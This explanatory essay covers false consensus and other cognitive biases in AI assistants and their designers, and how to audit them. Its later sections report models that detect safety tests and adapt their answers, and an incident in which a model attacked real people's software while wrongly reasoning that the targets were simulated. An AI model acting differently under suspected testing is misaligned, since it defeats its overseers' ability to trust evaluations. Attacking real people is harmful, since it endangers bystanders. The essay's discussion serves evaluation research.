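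#### Following the prompt

Choi and colleagues assigned choices to the models they tested. When free to choose, a model made the same choice for every character in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, which left no second group to compare. The researchers therefore inserted each option into the conversation as if the model had already chosen it, then asked what percentage of its peers would choose each. They report that the false consensus effect also appeared with free choices, but only four combinations included both choices.

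The inserted choice may have raised the estimate simply because it was in the prompt. An earlier experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. A useful control would attribute the choice to another student. If the gap stayed the same, the model would be following the prompt rather than favouring its own view.

Experiments in which Choi and colleagues gave the models reasons against their supposed choice support this explanation. On the supermarket story, Claude 3 Opus's gap went from 25.5 points to −29.5, and Mixtral's went from 40.5 to −33. The models' estimates of how many people would sign were now lower when the models had supposedly signed themselves. These estimates were just as inconsistent as before, in the opposite direction, although Choi and colleagues describe the method as a way to reduce false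 consensus. On the space story, the opposing arguments removed the gap for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

Longer reasoning reduced the false consensus effect in some tests and increased it in others. When Claude 3 Opus reasoned before answering, its gap on the supermarket story fell from 25.5 points to 6.6, but its gap on the space story rose from 9.1 to 15.9. GPT-4's gap on the space story fell from 20 to 0.3. When GPT-4 was also asked to reconsider its reasoning, its gap on the supermarket story rose from 8.3 to 24.5.

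Models can also underestimate how many others share their assigned view. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes simulated groups in which 80% of the members privately opposed a policy but often went along with it in discussion. Afterwards, the researchers asked the opponents what share of the others privately opposed it. The average estimates were 66% for GPT-4o mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. The discussion influenced the estimates more than the models' assigned opinions did.

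An assistant that has just recommended contesting a fine may overestimate how many people would contest one. A user can reduce this risk by asking how common a view is before asking for the assistant's advice.

### How well newer models estimate public opinion

All four models in Choi and colleagues' study are long out of date. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training. They measured a model's accuracy by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate:

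worth in respondents = average variance of one person's answer / model's average squared error

For example, if a population is split 60 to 40, a poll of 100 people typically misses the true split by about 5 percentage points. A model with the same typical error on such questions would be equivalent to 100 respondents.

The models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents on the new polls. This measure corresponds to *r* in the formula for the gap, so it can show how much one person's choice should affect a model's estimate. The gap should be 1/50, or 2 points, for a model worth 49 respondents and 12.5 points for one worth 7. On an older set of 961 survey questions, assuming that all the options were equally popular was worth four respondents, which would justify a gap of 20 points. The 1977 students' average gap was close to that, at 19 points, so they may have been reasoning sensibly from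 very little knowledge. Such a gap would be much harder to justify in a current model, at least on questions like those in the polls.

Asking a second model is a poor way to check the first model's estimate. When the best model was wrong by more than 5 points on the older questions, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. On the new polls, combining all 16 models was as accurate as surveying 50 respondents, compared with 49 for the best model alone. On surveys of populations with less presence online, such as those in Africa and Latin America, even the best model was only as accurate as surveying 13 to 17 respondents.

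#### Whether the errors favour the model's own view

Bang and colleagues measured how large the models' errors were, not whether those errors leaned towards the models' own opinions. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting came closer to testing this in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025). They asked 35 models, most of them now old, whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most other people would. The two answers matched about 90% of the time.

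A model that usually agrees with the majority can correctly give the same answer to both questions most of the time. But the models' own answers matched the human majority's on only about 72% of the statements, judging by their average scores, which left them in the minority on about 28%. They can have correctly reported this on at most 10% of the statements, the share on which their two answers differed. On the other 18% or more, nearly two thirds of their minority views, they wrongly answered that most people shared their view.

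The result of this rough calculation is consistent with false consensus, but it doesn't show the cause. A model's "own" opinion may itself be a guess about what people usually say, so one mistaken guess would make both answers wrong. To find out whether models do worse than people, we would also need the same calculation for the 2,046 people in the study.

Errors about politicians are similarly ambiguous. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined daily predictions from nine model versions during the 2024 US presidential election. All nine overestimated the share of voters with a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points too high, and internet access did not reliably reduce the error. Models that favoured Harris might have projected that opinion onto voters, or favourable coverage in the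 training text could have caused the error. The researchers did not compare the predictions with the models' own views.

Projection can't explain every error. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that, on a question about vaccine safety, GPT-5.4 mini predicted too much agreement and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted eight times the actual disagreement. Both models would presumably answer that vaccines are safe, so at least one of them was not projecting its own view.

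#### Asking for a spread of opinion

A developer who can't survey users may ask a model to play them, but this is likely to exaggerate how much users agree with each other. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared two ways of using GPT-4o mini to predict answers to 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. In one, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of a group, such as moderate white women. In the other, it directly estimated what percentage of the group would give each answer.

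The direct estimates were closer to the real answers in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. The role-played answers varied far too little, much as Choi and colleagues' 40 characters often made the same choice. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that models reproduced a group's spread of answers better when asked for it directly. A developer should therefore ask "What percentage of users would prefer the shorter answer?" rather than "You are a user. Which answer do you prefer?"

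Models can also estimate how people misjudge one another's views. Powdthavee and Geiger gave four models facts about 125 countries, including the share of people willing to pay for climate action, and asked them to predict what the public thought that share was. People underestimated the true share by an average of 29 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted an average underestimate of 27 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted only 14. The models were less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access.

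### When designers mistake their own preferences for users'

Evidence about the people who design assistants is mostly indirect. Choi and colleagues cite two studies of marketing managers, which found that managers projected their own preferences onto consumers and that empathy made this more likely. Managers who try to imagine being a customer may end up imagining what they themselves would want.

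Vague goals probably make false consensus among designers more likely. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found larger false consensus effects on questions that left more room for interpretation. Most people might agree that an assistant should be "friendly", but one designer may be thinking of a brief, polite reply and another of jokes and emoji. Each could be right that users want a friendly assistant but wrong about what users mean by "friendly". Showing users an example of each reply would reveal which kind they have in mind.

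Designers with unusual tastes will tend to make the largest errors. According to SPSP, a professional society for personality and social psychologists, the effect is much stronger among people in the minority. This is partly due to arithmetic. Suppose 30% of users prefer short answers and everyone follows Dawes's formula. Users who prefer short answers will guess that 67% agree with them, which is 37 points too high. Those who prefer long answers will also guess 67%, which is only 3 points too low. A team of programmers who use an assistant all day may be in the minority on many such questions.

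People who write tests for models may make the same mistake. Nguyen and colleagues point out that tests of common sense usually treat the designer's answers as what anyone would think. When other people relabelled the questions, they contradicted up to a quarter of the original answers in some tests. A model can then lose marks for disagreeing with the designer on a question that people disagree about.

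#### Other reasons for a mismatch

An assistant can behave in ways its users dislike without anyone having misjudged their preferences. Suppose an assistant adds safety warnings to every recipe and most users find them annoying. The designers may like the warnings and assume that users do too, which would be false consensus. Or the raters who rewarded the warnings may have been unusually cautious cooks. If the developer asked them only which answer they preferred, they reported their own taste correctly and made no claim about anyone else's. The company may also know that users dislike the warnings and include them anyway because they prevent accidents.

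These causes need different remedies. Accurate information about users would correct the designers' false belief, and a more representative group of raters would correct the skewed ratings. Neither would change a deliberate decision to put safety ahead of users' preferences. The company would have to defend that decision on other grounds.

Raters know which answer they prefer, but when asked which answer most users would prefer, they may treat their own taste as evidence about other people. Asking the second question can therefore introduce false consensus even in a perfectly representative group of raters.

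Comparing models' opinions with the public's can't separate these causes either. Parikh and colleagues describe earlier research that used Pew Research Center surveys and found that models reflected some groups' opinions well and others' poorly. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that models' default views resemble those of people with more education and higher social status. Training text, raters and company policy could each produce such a pattern.

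A company could test its designers for false consensus by asking each of them which options they prefer on a range of design questions and what percentage of users they think would agree. It could then survey users to check these estimates. If designers consistently overestimated support for the options they liked and underestimated it for those they disliked, that would suggest false consensus. If their estimates were accurate but the product still differed from what users wanted, the mismatch would have another cause.

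Krueger and Clement used a version of this method with 122 students and 40 personality statements. The students tended to overestimate agreement with statements they endorsed, relative to those they rejected, although the correlation was weak (0.16 on average). Their own answers were still useful evidence, because when the researchers statistically removed the influence of those answers, the students' estimates no longer separated common traits from rare ones. Designers who tried to ignore their own preferences completely might therefore make worse guesses.

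### Asking the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies and explained their choices. The model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

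People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and expressing uncertainty. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement between the public and one model's interpretation of the document. It doesn't measure how well OpenAI's staff understand the public, because the survey did not ask staff to predict the results. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation, which might have raised the agreement. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and all participants had to be able to read English.

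OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. During its review, it considered risks that the participants' rankings could not reveal, such as whether a more permissive rule would enable large-scale political manipulation. Rejecting a popular change for such a reason is a deliberate choice about values, and a developer can make it without misjudging what people want.

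Staff could still introduce false consensus when they interpret the answers. In one of OpenAI's two methods, a researcher read the participants' preferences and then proposed changes. This worked better than the automated method in at least one case, where the researcher inferred that people would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher may read her own opinion into an ambiguous comment. OpenAI did not check this directly by asking the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

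#### Disagreement among the public

Even a perfectly accurate survey can't identify one reply that suits everyone. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) examined the criteria for good replies that participants in OpenAI's survey had written and rated. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for a reply without religious commentary, while another called for relevant Islamic context.

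For each prompt, the researchers kept up to four highly rated criteria that did not conflict. They acknowledge that the resulting lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. Choosing only compatible criteria can therefore make the public look more united than it is.

Hitzig and colleagues then tested the criteria on new replies to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the reply that the criteria scored higher a little over 60% of the time. The criteria matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons. A developer who knows what users prefer on average will still often be wrong about a particular user, which is a reason to let users change the assistant's default style.

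Members of the public, like raters, may reward flattering answers that serve them badly. OpenAI's participants also ranked the replies to each prompt without weighing the trade-offs between principles. They could favour more permissive rules on erotica, for example, without considering how those rules might affect children. Surveys are therefore more useful for correcting false beliefs about what users want than for deciding what an assistant should do.

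#### Inexpensive ways to correct a false belief

Warning designers about false consensus is unlikely to be enough. Krueger and Clement explained the effect to some of their students and asked them to allow for it, but this did not reduce the bias. Showing students the true percentage after each estimate did not reduce it either, although the average error of their estimates fell from about 22 percentage points to 19.

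Real answers to the question should help more, and a company may not need many. If users are split 60 to 40 between two styles of reply, a random sample of 100 will typically estimate the split to within about 5 points. Bang and colleagues found that a model can add to such a survey. With the right weights, 100 people and a model worth 49 respondents are together worth 149 respondents. Models may be worth fewer respondents when predicting preferences between an assistant's replies than when predicting answers to political and social polls, so the company would first have to measure their accuracy on earlier surveys of its own users.

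Existing survey results can also improve a model's estimates. In a set of weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were worth 31 respondents when the prompt included no poll results, 39 when it included results for three other questions from the same poll, and 51 when it included results for half the questions. Adding 12 other models instead increased this by only 1.5 respondents. A company with a limited budget would therefore do better to ask real users a few questions than to ask more models to predict users' answers.

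## Audits and assurance

A company can survey its users and discover that it misjudged them, but outsiders cannot check this unless they can see the evidence. In an audit, someone who did not do the work examines that evidence. An audit for cognitive biases has to cover the assistant's answers, their effects on users and the developer's decisions.

### What an audit has to examine

| What the auditor examines | Useful evidence | Who holds it | What the auditor may miss |
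|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answers | Paired-prompt tests, calibration tests, long simulated conversations | Anyone can test a released assistant; only the developer has unreleased versions and, usually, internal probabilities | Biases in situations nobody tested; better behaviour when a model suspects a test |
| Effects on users | Experiments with and without the assistant; conversation logs | Researchers can run experiments; the developer has the logs | Harm that takes years to appear; what users would have done otherwise |
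| The developer's decisions | Forecasts, test plans and release memos written before the results | The developer | Reasons that nobody wrote down |

An assistant can do well on one kind of audit and badly on another. Suppose it answers 95% of questions correctly but sounds just as sure of its wrong answers. It would score well on an accuracy test, but an experiment with users might show that they accept nearly all the mistakes. Neither would show whether the developer's staff had noticed the problem and convinced themselves it didn't matter.

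Decisions are the hardest to audit because a single release provides little evidence. If staff were 90% sure that an update had no serious flaw and it turned out to have one, they may have been unlucky. But suppose they were 90% sure about each of 20 updates and six had serious flaws. If their confidence had been justified and the updates were independent, six or more would be seriously flawed only about 1% of the time. An auditor could make this calculation only if staff had recorded a probability before each release.

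Auditors have biases too, such as hindsight bias. The developer could reduce its effect by giving auditors the documents as they stood on the day of each release decision, with the outcomes removed and releases that turned out well and badly mixed together.

### What standards and law ask for

In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) set out the approach of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recognises that developers' own biases matter. They divide bias into systemic, statistical and human types, and include anchoring, confirmation bias and groupthink in the last. They warn that "simply increasing awareness of bias does not ensure control over it". Krueger and Clement's experiment supports this warning, since explaining false consensus did not reduce it.

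Schwartz and colleagues recommend "cultural effective challenge", in which developers question one another's modelling choices and defend their own methods to colleagues from different backgrounds and professions. They also recommend repeating impact assessments as the system changes, but note that the teams being assessed may have too much influence over the assessments. They warn against the McNamara fallacy, the belief that numbers are better and more objective than other observations. An auditor of the GPT-4o release could ask whether anyone had challenged the favourable numbers.

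They also reject the assumption that a person overseeing an automated system will catch its errors. Overseers have biases of their own, and experts in a subject may treat the system's output as more objective than their own judgement.

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, has more practical advice on testing. It suggests that developers set acceptance criteria at the start and have separate teams train and evaluate a model. It also suggests double-blind reviews or several experts for labels that depend on expert judgement. The report describes "experimenter's bias", in which developers keep training models until one confirms their existing beliefs. It also warns that using the developers' friends or colleagues as testers can invalidate a test.

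Both documents are less useful for measuring the biases themselves. Their formal measures mostly compare groups of people, for example by checking whether a system makes more errors about women than about men, so they would miss an anchor that shifted everyone's answers equally. Neither document is binding. An auditor would have to add paired-prompt and calibration tests and choose the limits for acceptable results.

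The EU AI Act creates a legal duty concerning one cognitive bias, automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The power to override matters because awareness alone may not be enough. It wasn't enough for most of the students Jones and colleagues warned.

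These duties have not started yet. As *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 14 will also apply to general chatbots only in limited cases. The listed uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so the rules may apply when an employer sets up a chatbot to rank applicants. They will not cover a person asking the same chatbot what salary to request, although the answer may affect that person's income for years.

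### An assurance case for one claim

Neither the guidance nor the law sets a limit on acceptable anchoring, so a developer has to state one and defend it. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. For example, a developer might claim that when the released assistant estimates pay and prices, irrelevant figures in users' messages have an average anchoring index below 0.05. At an index of 0.05, the assistant would suggest salaries £2,000 higher to users who mention a concert crowd of 60,000 than to users who mention a crowd of 20,000. The developer should explain why a shift of that size is tolerable, perhaps by showing that it rarely changes what people ask for.

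The tester draws 200 questions at random from the kinds that users ask, puts each one to the assistant many times with a high and a low figure, and calculates an index for each question. Suppose the average is 0.03 and the standard deviation between questions is 0.15. The highest average that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

0.03 + 1.645 × 0.15/√200 = 0.047

This is just below the limit, so the result supports the claim. With only 50 questions, the same average would give an upper limit of 0.065, which would not support the claim. But the smaller test would also find no statistically significant anchoring, because 0.03 would be within the range of chance. A developer could present that as a favorable result, although the test was too small to tell whether the claim is true.

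A good average alone does not establish the claim. The table lists the other conditions that must hold and what would invalidate each step of the argument.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The figures are irrelevant but realistic | People outside the team review the prompts | The prompts label the figures as random, and users' messages don't |
| The questions resemble users' questions | A random sample of the kinds of question in real conversations | The model has memorised most of the answers |
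| The average index is below 0.05 | The upper limit of 0.047 | An error in the scoring, or a choice of analysis made after seeing the results |
| The developer tested what it released | Records of the model version and its standing instructions | A later change to the model, instructions or memory |
| The assistant behaves the same way in use | The same test hidden inside ordinary requests | A larger shift when the model doesn't suspect a test |

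Even if every step holds, people may find the claim too reassuring. An assistant with an index of 0.18 on half the questions and −0.12 on the other half would produce the same average and standard deviation. Its answers would shift noticeably on every question, but in opposite directions on the two halves.

The developer therefore needs another claim, that large shifts are rare. If none of 300 randomly chosen questions had an index beyond 0.2 in either direction, and the test measured each index precisely, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such questions have an index beyond 0.2.

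### Whether assurance cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticizes the goal of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret what they find with that conclusion in mind. She would rather they try to show that the system is unsafe.

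The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had fatally undermined the safety case.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a risk, but they would change how people write assurance cases rather than abandon them. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they ask case authors to search for defeaters, reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. Case authors record each defeater and how they dealt with it, so a reviewer can see which doubts they considered.

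Their approach also includes assessing how well each piece of evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. Suppose staff chat with the assistant 20 times and notice no anchoring. If this has a 95% chance of happening when the claim is true and an 85% chance when it is false, it multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by only 1.1, so it adds almost no support, though it may feel like strong evidence. Passing a paired-prompt test multiplies the odds by 16 if the assistant would pass 80% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false.

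This addresses careless use of evidence well, but it only partly answers Leveson. People who want a release can fill a page with doubts that are easy to dismiss. Wason's students were free to try 1, 2, 3, but most never thought of it, so an instruction to look for counterexamples may not produce the right ones. It would be safer to give the search to a different team and reward it for defeating the claim. A company could also plant a known flaw in a practice case and see whether the reviewers find it.

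Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) offers some support to each side. Its section on misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, rests on eight reassuring claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Leveson distrusts this form of argument. But Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, though Claude is hardly an independent critic because Anthropic trained it.

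### Protecting the tests from the evaluators

Evaluators can also favour the result they hope for when they design and score a test. Preregistration, which Vaccaro recommends for anchoring experiments, limits this by fixing the prompts and analysis in advance. Without it, a tester who wanted a low bias figure could get one through the choice of method, while reporting every result accurately. A developer that wants to keep its prompts secret could leave a dated copy of the plan with an outside body.

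A preregistered test can still be a bad one, since a team that followed a plan to ask only about memorised facts would get a low index. Preregistration also helps little if the plan states only that the team will "assess anchoring", because that leaves all the choices open.

Blind grading hides information that could affect the grader's judgement. For a sycophancy test, the grader shouldn't know which answer came from the new model or which result the company wants. The grader shouldn't see earlier scores either, since most of the models in one experiment gave different ratings after seeing them. Blinding is less important for an anchoring test with numerical answers, because a program can score them.

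Blinding graders removes only the biases that depend on the hidden information, so a grader's preference for long answers or a familiar style will remain. Including some answers with known faults in each batch would help measure the remaining errors.

A preset release threshold stops a company from deciding what counts as good enough after it has seen the results. It is the safeguard that would have mattered most for GPT-4o, because a required limit on sycophancy would have forced OpenAI to measure it. Staff should still be able to override a threshold that turns out to be unreasonable, but someone should have to sign a written justification.

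Repeated attempts can defeat a threshold. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test, and the developer tests ten slightly different versions, all equally flawed. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

A developer that tests ten versions of an assistant on the same questions might sincerely but wrongly believe that the tenth fixed a problem. This is close to what ISO/IEC calls experimenter's bias. To prevent it, the developer can test the chosen version once more on questions it has never used, and report how many versions it tried.

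Thresholds that depend on judgement are weaker than numerical ones, such as an anchoring index of 0.05, because they leave more room for argument. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 2026 models were low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The Risk Report describes an updated version of that threshold. Updating a threshold can be sensible when people understand a risk better, but the threshold is a poor guard against wishful thinking if the company updates it when a model is close to crossing it.

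### Automated audits

Testing by hand covers few conversations, so developers increasingly have models conduct audits. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. A person writes a short description of a situation, such as a user seeking praise for a bad business plan. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any software the assistant can operate. The auditor can continue for many turns, and it can take back a message and try another approach. A judge model then scores the conversation for traits including sycophancy and encouraging a user's delusions.

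In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that measures one behaviour in depth. Given a description of the behaviour, Bloom identifies what to look for, generates scenarios, runs the conversations and scores them. One of the first behaviours Anthropic tested was "delusional sycophancy". To check the scoring, its researchers labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared their labels with scores from 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched the human labels best, with a correlation of 0.86.

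The researchers also tested Bloom on planted flaws. They instructed models to show ten different quirks, and Bloom distinguished these models from the ordinary model for nine of the ten. For the tenth, self-promotion, a manual check found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. The researchers knew about these quirks and had described them to Bloom, so the result doesn't show how often an automated audit finds a fault that nobody has thought of.

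Automated audits are suited to problems that develop over a long conversation, which single-question tests can't detect. But the automated judge has biases too, and even an accurate judge can give a misleading total when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations contain serious sycophancy, and the judge catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the others. It would flag 80 conversations correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about one flag in seven would be right. The share of conversations flagged would be 5.75%, almost six times the true rate of sycophancy.

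If people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations, the auditor can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the total:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05), or 1%. The correction fails if the judge makes different mistakes on a new model, so people have to repeat the check for each release.

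An open-ended audit has no control conversation for comparison. If the assistant agrees with a user who thinks her business plan is excellent, it may be deferring to her opinion, or the plan may be excellent. The auditor could repeat the conversation with a user who presents the same plan but doubts it. If the assistant agrees with both users, the auditor can tell that at least one answer is wrong without judging the plan.

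### Models that suspect a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or replies from simulated software can reveal that a model is being tested.

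The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the same problem in its own tests. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI's researchers had expected oversight to become harder. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) assessed how this might happen, partly from 25 interviews with experts. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected.

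A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs that such suspicion had affected what the model did. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each conversation, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test seemed connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the conversations reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% figure doesn't conflict with AISI's 96%, because they come from different tests and measure different things.

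cheema's objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. Without one, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the other results. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 2% of the conversations in which it acts on a suspicion of being tested and in 10% of the rest. If it does so 43% of the time, the audit will find an overall rate of

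0.43 × 2% + 0.57 × 10% = 6.6%

If the assistant never identifies ordinary conversations as possible tests, the real rate might be 10%. But the conversations it identified as possible tests may also have differed in other ways, such as having more dramatic subjects. In a better experiment, researchers would write a more realistic and a less realistic version of each request, assign the versions at random and compare the answers.

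In anchoring tests, a model detecting that it is being tested probably matters most when the test copies a famous experiment. A question about a wheel of fortune and African countries is much easier to recognize as a test than a request for help with a budget that happens to mention a flight number. Tests of cognitive bias may therefore be easier to disguise than tests of whether a model will attack a computer network, because people ask for help with things like budgets every day.

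A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated also shouldn't excuse bad behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

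Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The same rule makes sense for sycophancy. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good answers are weak evidence of how it treats users, but flattery is still worth investigating, especially if the model should have had a reason to hide it.

### Outside evaluators and their independence

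However good the tests of an assistant are, an outsider needs to see what the developer saw to judge whether the developer interpreted them fairly. The leading companies began to allow more of this access in late 2026, although the published reviews concern misalignment and severe risks, not anchoring or overconfidence.

Evaluators had much less information under the older arrangement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

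Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

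This difference in reasons matters because training that made one model safe may also make the next one safe, whereas a model's inability to do great harm is less reassuring as models become more capable. An audit that checked only whether Anthropic's conclusion was correct would have missed this. Similarly, a company may reason badly and still release a good assistant, and a record of good outcomes can hide the bad reasoning for some time.

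Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms that let METR examine much more, giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

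OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

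Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. The lack of a veto answers part of his objection, but Anthropic still chose the evaluator and granted the access. Anthropic's stated criteria for independence include that the evaluator hold no equity in the company, which addresses financial ties but not friendships. Friends in the same field may also share assumptions about which risks matter, and could overlook the same problem without meaning to protect each other.

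METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on important points in both of its reviews, which is some evidence of independence. The reviews can't show which problems METR missed or chose not to pursue. A second evaluator with different training and no social ties to Anthropic would be a useful check, particularly if both evaluators wrote down their conclusions before comparing them.

The same access could help detect biases in ordinary product decisions. An evaluator inside the company could collect staff forecasts before each release and compare them with later decisions and results. But staff may forecast cautiously if they know an outsider will read their answers. Asking everyone for a probability and scoring it afterwards would discourage this, since a person who always said 50% would score poorly whenever the answer was fairly clear.
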